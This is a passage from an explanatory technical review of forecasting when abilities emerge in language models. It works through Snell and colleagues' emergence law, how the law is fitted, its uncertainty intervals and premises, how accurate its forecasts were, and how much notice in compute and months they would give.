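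But Qwen2.5-Math was already good at mathematics, while the OpenLLaMA 3B checkpoints scored under 3% on GSM8K. Wang and Heckel warn that rewarding the most common answer can fail if a model lacks basic competence. If a model is nearly always wrong, its most common answer will usually be wrong too, and the training would reinforce mistakes. Their result shows that unfamiliarity can hide considerable skill on problems with worked solutions, but it can't show that the OpenLLaMA checkpoints had any such skill.

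Both studies used enough training data that fine-tuning could have taught the models some of the ability. This is especially true of the study of many model families, in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned for GSM8K on about 600,000 examples, or 200 million tokens. Snell and colleagues used only the benchmark's own training set of about 7,500 problems. The shift in their experiment is harder to attribute to extensive arithmetic training, though several thousand worked solutions could still teach a model something.

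### Measuring how much a model absorbs

A more general approach is to measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the answer to example $i$ just before it trains on that example, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the logarithms are base 2, loss is measured in bits, and a model that gives each of four options a 25% probability has a loss of 2 bits per question.

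Two hypothetical models both start at a loss of 2 bits per question, train on 10,000 examples and finish at 0.5 bits. One stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.5, so its EDL is $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ bits. The other improves linearly over all 10,000 examples, so its loss averages 0.75 bits above the final level and its EDL is 7,500 bits. Both finish with the same loss, but the first behaves like a model whose ability only had to be drawn out, and the second like one that had to learn the task.

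A single example can be enough when the prompt doesn't make clear which of its abilities the model should use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One solved example shows which kind of answer is expected. But if a task has many separate parts, the model needs examples of most of them before it can do well on new questions.

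They therefore expect that, as the training set grows, the EDL per example will fall steadily when fine-tuning draws out an ability, because later examples add little, but can rise at first when it teaches one. They also found that teaching models multiplication beforehand in a different notation cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure to several model families and finds that a few bits from one example can often produce much of a model's best performance, provided the model already has the ability.

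The OpenLLaMA results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't only draw out an existing ability. On MMLU and GSM8K, the elbow kept moving as the training sets grew from a few hundred examples to several thousand. If a handful of examples were enough to draw the ability out, nearly all of the shift would have come with the smallest sets. However, slow learning of the format could produce the same trend on MMLU. Bunn and colleagues found that scores in the lettered format kept rising up to 50,000 SWAG examples, and their SWAG-trained model had not mastered the letters after 32,000.

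The success of rank-1 LoRA is compatible with either explanation, although such a simple correction may seem to favour drawing out. MMLU's test set, which Snell and colleagues used for training, has about 14,000 questions. At 2 bits each, a model that starts by guessing evenly can learn at most about 28,000 bits from the answers. Rank-1 corrections to just two matrices in every layer of the 3B model would contain over 300,000 trainable numbers, so each number would need to store less than a tenth of a bit. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per number when they draw out an ability, but only above about 1 bit per number when they teach one. Rank-1 LoRA therefore had enough capacity to teach whatever the MMLU answers could teach.

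Training far fewer parameters would be a better test. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. If training so few parameters moved the MMLU elbow, it would be strong evidence that the pre-emergence checkpoints already had most of the ability.

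The answer may also depend on the amount of training data. An Alignment Forum post, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, compares training on correct labels with training on the model's own labels. With about 2,000 examples, the best method without correct labels recovered 91–99% of the gain from correct labels. With about 30,000, the advantage of correct labels was larger, which suggests that the models were learning something they could not have supplied themselves. The MMLU training sets in the OpenLLaMA experiment ranged from about 900 to 14,000 questions, so training on the smaller sets may have mostly drawn out ability, while training on the larger ones also taught some.

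If fine-tuning both draws out an ability and teaches it, that would matter for the forecast. Snell and colleagues measure how the elbow moves over hundreds and thousands of examples and extend the trend down to the few examples in a prompt. If a model learns only the format from its first few hundred examples and starts to gain knowledge after that, the trend could bend somewhere below the size of the smallest training set, where there are no measurements to show it.

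## The emergence law and how it is fitted

To turn the moving elbow into a forecast, Snell and colleagues fit a curve to it. They fine-tune a set of checkpoints on several amounts of data, score every resulting model, and look for the curve that best accounts for all the scores at once. They then read the curve at the number of examples in a prompt and put an interval around the answer. Their name for the curve is an emergence law:

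$$E(D) = k\,\log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$E(D)$ is the pretraining loss at the elbow after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted to the data. $C$ is the loss at the elbow for a single example, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. A larger $k$ means that fine-tuning moves the elbow further. If $\alpha$ is 1, every doubling of $D$ moves the elbow by the same amount, and if it is above 1, later doublings move it more than earlier ones.

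As an invented example, take natural logarithms with $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$. For 500 examples the logarithm is about 6.21, so

$$E(500) = 0.01 \times 6.21^2 + 1.80 \approx 2.19$$

| Examples | Elbow (nats) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.58 | After fine-tuning on 7,000 examples, models with a loss below 2.58 beat the floor |
| 500 | 2.19 | After fine-tuning on 500 examples, only models below 2.19 do |
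| 5 | 1.83 | Forecast: with five examples in a prompt, only models below 1.83 will |

Suppose the strongest model available has a loss of 1.95 nats. It is past the elbow after fine-tuning on 500 examples but should still be at chance with a five-example prompt. The forecaster predicts that the ability will appear in prompted models once the loss falls by another 0.12 nats. The forecaster can check the first two rows of the table but not the third, because with fewer than about 48 examples the elbow is at a lower loss than any available model has reached, so every available model scores at chance.

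### Collecting the scores

The fit needs fine-tuned checkpoints on both sides of the elbow. Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3B OpenLLaMA checkpoints and held out the 7B and 13B models to check the forecasts. The smallest fine-tuning sets are the most useful because they are closest to the size of a prompt, but they are also the most affected by which examples they contain, so the researchers drew two random samples of each fraction.

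The four tasks took 524 fine-tuning runs in total, not counting the trial runs used to choose the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. Each new task needs its own set of runs, but these start from existing checkpoints, so they require no pretraining.

$D$ counts distinct examples, and a model may see each one many times. Snell and colleagues list one training recipe per task. The MMLU recipe uses batches of 256 questions and a warm-up of 24 batches. The smallest fraction contains about 880 questions, so one pass through it takes fewer than four batches and the warm-up lasts about seven passes. If a recipe suits large sets better than small ones, the difference will look like a shift in the elbow.

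Even the smallest sets are much larger than a prompt. The largest MMLU set is 16 times the size of the smallest, which is itself 176 times the size of a five-example prompt. On the logarithmic scale that the law uses, the unmeasured gap between the prompt and the smallest set is nearly twice as wide as the range the sets cover.

### One fit for all the scores

Fitting a separate bent line for each amount of data, then drawing a curve through the elbows, would leave some of the lines poorly determined. For MMLU, it would mean estimating 21 constants for seven amounts of data, with only six checkpoints to fit each line. At the smallest amounts, perhaps one or two checkpoints are past the elbow, which is too few to determine both the slope and the starting point.

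Snell and colleagues instead put the emergence law inside the bent line:

$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B$$

The same five constants ($A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$) apply to all 78 MMLU scores. In the earlier example, suppose the floor $B$ is 25%, the slope $A$ is 50 points per nat, and a checkpoint has a loss of 2.00. The formula then gives 25% with a five-example prompt, about 34% after fine-tuning on 500 examples and about 54% after 7,000. Fitting minimizes the squared error between such predictions and the measured scores.

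The fit weights each squared error in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so a run on a sixteenth of the MMLU questions counts 16 times as much as a run on all of them. Because there are also two samples of each fraction, the smallest fraction carries 34% of the total weight of the fine-tuning runs and the full set only 1%. This favours the runs whose data is closest in size to a few-shot prompt, but those runs are also the noisiest.

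The researchers can also include the prompted scores of the same checkpoints, setting $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. These scores are all near chance, but they still limit where the elbow can be. If a model at 1.95 nats fails with five examples, the elbow for five examples can't be much above 1.95, though it could be anywhere below that.

Mixing prompted and fine-tuned scores creates a problem, because fine-tuning also raises the floor. A weak model might score 25% when prompted and 27% after learning which answer is commonest. With a single floor, the fit could account for the extra two points by placing the fine-tuned elbow too early. An optional constant, $\Delta$, prevents this:

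$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B + \Delta \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The last symbol equals 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a prompted one, so in this case $\Delta$ would be two points. Including the prompted scores and $\Delta$ improved the forecasts slightly.

### Searching for the best constants

No formula gives the best constants directly, so Snell and colleagues searched for them, adapting a procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022 to fit scaling laws for pretraining loss. They first tried every combination of 41 slopes, 11 floors, 21 values of $k$, 19 of $\alpha$ and 21 of $C$, nearly 3.8 million in all. They then ran L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that repeatedly adjusts the constants to reduce the error, from each of the best 100,000 combinations and kept the best result.

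The fit uses many starting points because L-BFGS only moves toward lower error and can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. It can also get stuck if the starting constants put the elbow at a lower loss than any checkpoint has. The formula then predicts the floor for every model, so small changes to $k$, $\alpha$ or $C$ don't change the error, and the optimizer has no gradient to follow.

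This is common practice, and Snell and colleagues describe it more fully than most. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that over half of the papers it covered gave little or no information about how the curves were fitted.

The procedure can still miss the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard search from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of models. The resulting fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the search's result, and extended them to 300 times the largest training run. The compute these curves predicted for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of models. These figures don't carry over to the emergence law, because the curves predict pretraining loss and Snell and colleagues used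 many more starting points. But the emergence law is also a constant plus a power term, extended well beyond its data, and a more thorough search can't determine which curve is right if several fit the data equally well.

### The interval around the forecast

Because the scores are noisy, many sets of constants fit almost as well as the best one. Snell and colleagues gave each set a probability according to its error:

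$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-\text{loss}(\theta)/T}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the constants together, the loss is the weighted squared error of the fit (not pretraining loss), and $T$ is the temperature. Before seeing the data, they treated all values of the constants as equally likely. They then drew 100,000 sets of constants with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard algorithm for sampling from such distributions. Each set gives one value for the few-shot elbow, and the middle 90% of those values form the interval.

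The temperature determines how quickly probability falls as the fit gets worse. If two sets of constants have errors that differ by 0.00001, the better one is 2.7 times as probable as the other at a temperature of $10^{-5}$, and about 22,000 times as probable at $10^{-6}$. In a textbook problem, the noise in the scores would determine the temperature. With $n$ equally weighted scores and normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, it would be $2\sigma^2/n$, which is about $10^{-5}$ for 78 scores and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

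Snell and colleagues set the temperature by hand. Without tuning, the sampler was unstable and produced extreme values. They tried seven temperatures from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-9}$, each a tenth of the one before, and kept the highest at which the peak of the distribution was centred on the best fit. Near a smooth minimum, the width of the interval grows with the square root of the temperature, so moving one step along this list would widen or narrow the interval by a factor of about three.

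That makes it hard to take "90%" literally. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, study distributions of this kind, which start from a measure of error rather than a full statistical model. They show that a tuning constant equivalent to the temperature controls the spread, and that the data do not directly reveal its right value. They resample the data and adjust the constant until a 90% region would contain the true value about 90% of the time. The rule that Snell and colleagues used tests the centre of the distribution but not its width.

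They also checked the intervals separately with the bootstrap, which needs no temperature. They drew 1,000 new datasets at random from the measured scores, again giving the small fine-tuning sets more weight, and refitted the law to each. The two methods generally gave similar intervals, though on GSM8K the sampled interval was more than three times as wide as the bootstrap one.

### Four premises behind the forecast

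The forecast assumes that pretraining loss captures all that matters about a model, that the slope and floor are the same at every amount of data, that the elbow follows the fitted curve down to the number of examples in a prompt, and that a prompt of $N$ examples acts like fine-tuning on $N$ examples. A correct forecast on an old benchmark supports these assumptions only as a group, because an error in one can offset an error in another.

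If loss captures everything relevant, two models from one family with the same loss should get similar scores after the same fine-tuning. A clear difference between them would refute the premise. The OpenLLaMA models passed this test across three sizes, but only with the full training sets.

When models are trained with different settings, the one with the lower pretraining loss can do worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Among OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

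The learning rate could be a problem even within one training run, because developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on. Springer and colleagues point out that checkpoints from a single run therefore differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they have seen. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models pretrained without this decay did better after fine-tuning. An intermediate checkpoint might therefore be easier to fine-tune than a finished model with the same loss. The effect was probably small in OpenLLaMA, where results for the 3B and 7B models agreed even though a late 3B checkpoint can have the same loss as an earlier 7B one.

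The shared slope matters most when few checkpoints score above the floor. Suppose that after fine-tuning on 500 examples, only one checkpoint is above the 25% floor, with a loss of 2.00 nats and a score of 34%. A slope of 50 points per nat puts the elbow at about 2.18, while a slope of 100 puts it at 2.09, which also changes the forecast for a prompt. The law assumes that the slope and floor are the same for every amount of data. Fitting a separate bent line to each amount and finding clearly different slopes or floors would refute this. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their law, but the slope doesn't change with the amount of data in any of them.

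Van Adrichem and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on hints. In their formula, a bigger hint shifts the curve of accuracy against scale without changing its shape, which they found more reasonable for some model families than for others. When the hint was a worked solution with some words masked, one joint formula missed the measured accuracies by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.8 for separate curves for each model and each hint level. Sharing a shape therefore made the fit less accurate, but it left far fewer constants to estimate.

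The premise that the elbow follows the curve down to prompt size is the hardest to check in advance. In the worked example, the emergence law can be swapped for an ordinary power law in $D$:

$$E(D) = 0.4134\,D^{0.1331} + 1.241$$

Between 500 and 7,000 examples, the two curves differ by at most a thousandth of a nat, so no realistic experiment in that range could distinguish them. At five examples, the power law gives 1.75 nats instead of 1.83, a gap about as large as the one between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2. Neither kind of interval accounts for this difference, because both keep the formula fixed.

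Snell and colleagues also tried an ordinary power law, and the logarithmic version generally gave better forecasts on their four tasks. That is a reason to prefer it, but they could only compare the two because they already knew where the few-shot elbows were. A direct test would be to fine-tune stronger models, already past the few-shot elbow, on 10, 30 or 100 examples. If the resulting elbows did not fall on the curve, the premise would be wrong for that task.

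The most doubtful step is treating a prompt of $N$ examples like fine-tuning on $N$ examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle et al., 2025) compared the two on 23 difficult tasks with Google's Gemma 2 models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The prompted models used whichever number of examples worked best, up to 100.

| Model | Prompted, 30 available | Fine-tuned on 30 | Prompted, about 150 available | Fine-tuned on about 150 |
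|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 37.2 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 57.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 69.7 |
| 27B | 64.6 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 72.6 |

Prompting worked better with 30 examples, but fine-tuning was well ahead with 150. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern with example counts closer to those of a real prompt. With four examples, prompting reached 77.7% and ordinary fine-tuning 68.1%. With 32, fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 90.5% against 89.6%. If a handful of examples helps more in a prompt than in fine-tuning, the law evaluated at $N$ will tend to predict the few-shot elbow too late. However, these models could already learn the tasks from a prompt, which a pre-emergence model cannot do.

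In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages from between 1 and 1,024 sample strings, using the same strings for prompting and fine-tuning. Larger models learned better than smaller ones from prompts, but not from fine-tuning. If benchmark tasks behave the same way, the few-shot elbow may partly reflect how well a model learns from its prompt, which fine-tuned scores would not track.

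A long prompt would directly test whether prompts and fine-tuning are interchangeable, but Snell and colleagues tried only short ones. If the two are interchangeable, 500 solved examples in the prompt should put the elbow in the worked example at 2.19 nats, as fine-tuning on them does. If the elbow stayed near 1.83, they would not be. The law can't describe a prompt with no examples, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

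The forecast can still be accurate when the two match loosely, because $D_0$ only has to give roughly the right height on the curve. Snell and colleagues found that moderate changes to $D_0$ made little difference to their forecasts.

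## How accurate the forecasts were and how far ahead they reached

Snell and colleagues tested the emergence law by comparing its forecasts from the 3B OpenLLaMA V1 checkpoints with the actual elbows, which they found by fitting a bent line to the few-shot scores of the 3B, 7B and 13B models together. The 7B and 13B models pass the elbow on every task before their training ends. The researchers counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual elbow.

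| Task | Forecast (nats) | Actual elbow (nats) | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022, too early |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041, too early |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003, too early |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064, too late |

All four forecasts pass easily. A forecast loss that is too high predicts emergence too early, in too weak a model. The CoLA forecast was too low, so it predicted emergence too late. Models with losses between 1.833 and 1.769 nats could already judge grammar from a prompt, though the law predicted that the ability had not yet emerged in them.

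If a forecast is too early, a government prepares for an ability sooner than it needs to, but if the forecast is too late, the government may treat a model as harmless when it already has the ability. Only one of the four forecasts was late. It had the largest error, but one case is too few to establish a pattern. One might have expected more late forecasts, because a handful of examples tends to help more in a prompt than in fine-tuning.

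The actual elbows are also estimates. Snell and colleagues got them by applying the same curve-fitting procedure to noisy scores, and give no margin of error for them. The forecast error of 0.003 nats on CommonsenseQA is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the actual elbow.

### Whether the 90% intervals held up

If the forecasts are well calibrated, the 90% intervals should contain the actual elbow about 90% of the time. The next table gives the intervals from sampling and from the bootstrap.

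| Task | Actual elbow | 90% interval, sampling | 90% interval, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.978 to 2.036 |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.818 to 1.871 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.723 to 1.863 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.738 to 1.798 |

Both methods miss on MMLU and CoLA. The MMLU misses are small, at 0.011 and 0.004 nats, and noise in the actual elbow could explain them. The CoLA misses are about 0.03 nats, which is harder to explain by noise.

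If the intervals really had 90% coverage and the tasks were independent, the chance of two or more misses in four would be

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 5\%$$

With 50% coverage, the chance would be 69%. The misses are therefore some evidence that the intervals are too narrow, but four tasks are too few to determine the coverage. Two hits in four give a 95% confidence interval for the coverage of about 7% to 93%. Even four hits would have proved little, since intervals with 70% coverage would produce four hits about a quarter of the time. The forecasts also aren't independent, because all four rely on checkpoints from a single 3B training run, and a quirk of that run could affect all of them.

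Two more MMLU forecasts show how easily a miss can become a hit. With loss measured on C4, both intervals contained the V1 models' elbow of 2.226 nats. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for OpenLLaMA V2, a second series trained on a different mix of text. The sampling interval barely contained that series' actual elbow of 2.318, and the bootstrap interval ended at 2.311.

For GSM8K, the best fit puts the elbow at 2.006 nats, just outside its own sampling interval, which runs from 2.003 to 1.813. Most of the sampled curves put emergence later than the best fit does, and the interval has a long tail towards stronger models. Reporting only the best fit would leave out these later estimates.

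### Forecasting from weaker checkpoints

The forecasts so far used the finished 3B model. To find out how much earlier they could have made these forecasts, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest checkpoints one at a time and refitted the law. The table gives the resulting errors in nats.

| Strongest checkpoint used (training tokens) | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
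| 1 trillion | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 839 billion | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 629 billion | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 419 billion | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 210 billion | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

Half of these 20 forecasts are within 0.1 nats, but only six of the 16 made without the finished model are. Some of the failures were to be expected. MMLU started with six checkpoints, so the forecast in its last row uses only two, which is too few to fit a bent line.

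From these results, the researchers calculated a lead for each task by dividing the compute of the first model past emergence by the compute of the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast. On MMLU, the 629-billion-token checkpoint took about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and the first model past emergence took about $5 \times 10^{22}$, which gives a lead of 4.3. The leads on the other tasks are 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The first model past emergence is the first saved checkpoint beyond the elbow, so a lead measured to the elbow would be somewhat smaller.

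The GSM8K figure depends on a generous rule. The forecast succeeded at 210 billion tokens but failed at 419 billion. Snell and colleagues still count the earlier success because the failure missed the pass mark by only 0.01 nats and was probably noise. That is reasonable, but the success could just as easily be luck. Counting back only to the first failure would measure the lead from the 629-billion-token checkpoint, which took three times as much compute as the 210-billion-token one, and reduce it from 3.9 to 1.3.

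A second problem with the GSM8K lead is that the first three forecasts in the table each used at least one model already past the elbow. Loss falls during training, so the three 3B checkpoints past the elbow must be the last three, at 629 billion, 839 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The last two forecasts used only models before the elbow, and one of those narrowly failed. A forecaster could not have known from the checkpoints' low scores that they had passed the elbow. But the 629-billion-token checkpoint took only three times the compute of the 210-billion-token one, so by a strict count the lead is at most a factor of 3.

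On CommonsenseQA, the errors are erratic. The most accurate forecast of all was off by only 0.003 nats, but when the researchers removed a single checkpoint, the error rose to 0.985, one of the worst. Removing another checkpoint brought it back down to 0.102, just too large to count as a success. Had that forecast passed, the official lead on CommonsenseQA would have been about 3 instead of 1.9. These swings suggest that the first result was partly due to chance.

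A forecaster working on a new task could not tell from the intervals that the fit had gone wrong. In nine of the ten failures, at least 95% of the sampled values were more than 0.09 nats from the actual elbow. The CommonsenseQA forecast that missed by 0.102 nats had one of the narrowest intervals in the study, with nearly all its sampled values off by between 0.098 and 0.104 nats.

Some failures would have been obvious. An error of 2.217 nats on CoLA puts the elbow either at 4.05, which the models would have passed long ago, or below zero, which is impossible for a loss. The 0.985 error on CommonsenseQA is more worrying. Snell and colleagues published only the size of the error, not its direction, but an elbow at 2.81 would contradict the chance-level scores of the prompted checkpoints, so the forecast was presumably about 0.84. A forecaster would have concluded that the ability was extremely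 remote, but it appeared in a model with little more than twice the compute.

### What a tenth of a nat is worth

The pass mark of 0.1 nats is less strict than it sounds, because it covers a wide range of models. In the LLaMA 2 family, 0.1 nats is the difference between the 13B model (1.675 nats) and the 34B model (1.575), which has 2.6 times as many parameters. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the larger model also took about 2.6 times the compute.

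If an ability emerged at the 34B model's loss, forecasts of 1.675 and 1.475 would both count as successes. The first corresponds to the 13B model and the second to a model stronger than the 70B version, whose loss is 1.5. A range this wide would do little to help a developer decide which of these models to test for a dangerous ability.

The four main forecasts were much more accurate than the pass mark required. By the same conversion, the CoLA error corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 in parameters, the MMLU error to about 1.5 and the GSM8K error to about 1.2. These figures are rough because LLaMA 2 and OpenLLaMA were trained on different text, so a difference of 0.1 nats may not correspond to the same factor in parameters for both.

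The tolerance matters more for the leads because they are small. A factor of 2.6 is larger than the lead on CoLA (2.3) or CommonsenseQA (1.9). If the conversion holds even roughly for OpenLLaMA, a forecaster could have met the tolerance on both tasks without fine-tuning, by predicting that the ability would emerge at the loss of the strongest model available. Snell and colleagues do not compare their law with a simple guess like this.

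MMLU is a harder test of the emergence law. A lead of 4.3 corresponds to about 0.15 nats on the LLaMA 2 scale, so the simple guess could well have failed there. The law was off by 0.076 nats. MMLU is therefore the best evidence that the forecasts were accurate because fine-tuning adds information about where the elbow is, and not just because the elbow was close.

### Choosing the curve on the tasks it had to predict

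The accuracy figures are also probably a little too favorable, because the researchers used the same four tasks to choose the law and to report its accuracy. The logarithmic version generally beat the ordinary power law on those tasks, but some of its success was probably luck, so it will tend to do a little worse on a new task.

Snell and colleagues report only a few candidate curves, which limits the risk that the chosen one fit the four elbows by chance. With dozens of candidates, one would be likely to fit them by accident.

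They also varied the low-data limit $D_0$, the amount of data at which they read the law to stand for a prompt. Their default was the number of examples in the prompt, $N$, and they also tried 1, $2N$ and $10N$. The default generally gave the best forecasts. That moderate changes had little effect is less reassuring than it looks, because the curve flattens out at small amounts of data. Its slope against $\log D$ is

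$$\frac{dE}{d(\log D)} = k\,\alpha\,(\log D)^{\alpha - 1}$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1, this shrinks to zero as $D$ approaches 1. In the earlier invented example, with $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$, the forecast is 1.80 nats for one example, 1.83 for five and 1.85 for ten. Any curve of this shape gives similar forecasts for similar small values of $D_0$, even if it is the wrong curve. The check therefore shows that the exact choice of $D_0$ is not critical, but it can't show that the real elbow flattens the same way.

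Snell and colleagues also tested the forecasts with fewer checkpoints. With only the six they had first planned to use for every task, the errors are 0.010 nats on GSM8K, 0.041 on MMLU, 0.075 on CommonsenseQA and 0.118 on CoLA, so the CoLA forecast would have failed. They added weaker checkpoints for a reason unrelated to the actual elbows, but the score of four out of four depends on that decision. They also tried using only three of the six, spaced evenly through training, and six of the eight resulting forecasts, two for each task, succeeded. The forecasts are similarly sensitive to which amounts of fine-tuning data are included in the fit.

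OpenLLaMA V2 is the most independent evidence against the objection. Its models were trained on different text and use a different tokenizer, and the actual elbow moved accordingly. The law's forecast was 2.311 nats on the C4 scale, 0.007 below the actual 2.318. But the task was MMLU again, and the models were the same sizes as before. A cleaner test would be to fix the curve, the checkpoints and $D_0$ in advance, then forecast the few-shot elbows for several new tasks without having seen them.

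### From compute to months

In the best cases, which are often rounded to "4x", the first model to show an ability took about four times as much training compute as the strongest model used to forecast it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* states that the method can anticipate abilities "up to four times earlier than traditional methods", but the factor of four measures compute rather than time. It also doesn't compare the method with an older one, since Snell and colleagues knew of no earlier method for models still at chance.

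How much warning that gives depends on how fast developers scale up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks AI development, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a lead of $r$ is worth

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln 5}$$

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, which produces the range in the last column.

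| Task | Lead in compute | Months at 5x a year | Months at 6x to 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 10.9 | 9.8 to 12.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 10.1 | 9.1 to 11.8 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 6.2 | 5.6 to 7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 to 5.6 |

If a frontier developer's models behaved like OpenLLaMA, the method would give between five and eleven months of notice. A forecast counts as successful if it is within a factor of 2.6, which is about seven months on the same scale, so a successful forecast on CoLA or CommonsenseQA could be wrong by more than the notice it gave.

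The estimate of five to eleven months' notice assumes that compute rises smoothly, but a developer that trains its next model with ten times the compute would exceed the whole lead in one step. Better training methods would also shorten the notice, because they let a model reach the same loss with less compute. The forecaster also needs part of those months to collect fine-tuning data and run the experiments.

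Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the lead time. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Unless they compensated with more chips, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the MMLU lead would be nearly 14 months.

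Snell and colleagues consider a fourfold lead too short for some high-stakes uses. They contrast it with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities that smaller models had already begun to show. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since forecast GSM8K accuracy across an equally large gap by giving weak models hints. At fivefold growth a year, a 1,000-fold lead amounts to a little over four years.

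## How the forecast depends on the fine-tuning data

An ordinary power law can match the emergence law at hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning examples and still give a different forecast for a prompt with five examples. Two versions of the emergence law with different values of the exponent $\alpha$ can also agree in that range and differ at five examples.

Take the invented example again, and suppose that a forecaster knows just two elbows, 2.186 nats after fine-tuning on 500 examples and 2.584 after 7,000. For any exponent, there is a curve that passes through both points exactly:

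$$k = \frac{2.584 - 2.186}{(\ln 7000)^{\alpha} - (\ln 500)^{\alpha}}, \qquad C = 2.186 - k\,(\ln 500)^{\alpha}$$

The table gives the elbow in nats for three exponents.

| Examples | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.584 | 2.584 | 2.584 |
| 2,000 | 2.395 | 2.378 | 2.361 |
| 500 | 2.186 | 2.186 | 2.186 |
| 100 | 1.943 | 2.012 | 2.061 |
| 5 (forecast) | 1.491 | 1.825 | 1.979 |

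The forecasts for a five-example prompt are about 1.49, 1.83 and 1.98 nats. That range is about twice the gap between the 7B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2.

Another measurement at 2,000 examples would barely help to choose between the curves, because neighbouring curves are only 0.017 nats apart there. With a slope of 50 points per nat, that changes a checkpoint's score by less than one point, while a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A measurement at 100 examples would be much more useful, because a checkpoint with a loss of 1.95 nats would score 25% if $\alpha$ is 1, 28% if it is 2 and 31% if it is 3. But 1.95 nats is the loss of the strongest model in the example, and a checkpoint at 2.10 would score 25% in all three cases. Small fine-tuning sets distinguish the curves best, but they leave the fewest models above chance.

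The scores of prompted models can rule out forecasts that put emergence too early, but not ones that put it too late. Snell and colleagues started their search from exponents between 1 and 10. With an exponent of 10, the forecast here would be 2.17 nats, and the strongest checkpoint should already score about 36% with a five-example prompt. It scores at chance, so the forecaster can reject that curve. But a chance score can't rule out the forecast of 1.49 nats. So when the data determine the curve poorly, the largest errors will tend to be forecasts that are too late.

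### Leaving out the smallest or largest sets

Snell and colleagues refitted the law after removing some of the data amounts. The table gives the error of each forecast in nats, and an error above 0.1 counts as a failure.

| Data amounts removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Smallest | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Two smallest | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
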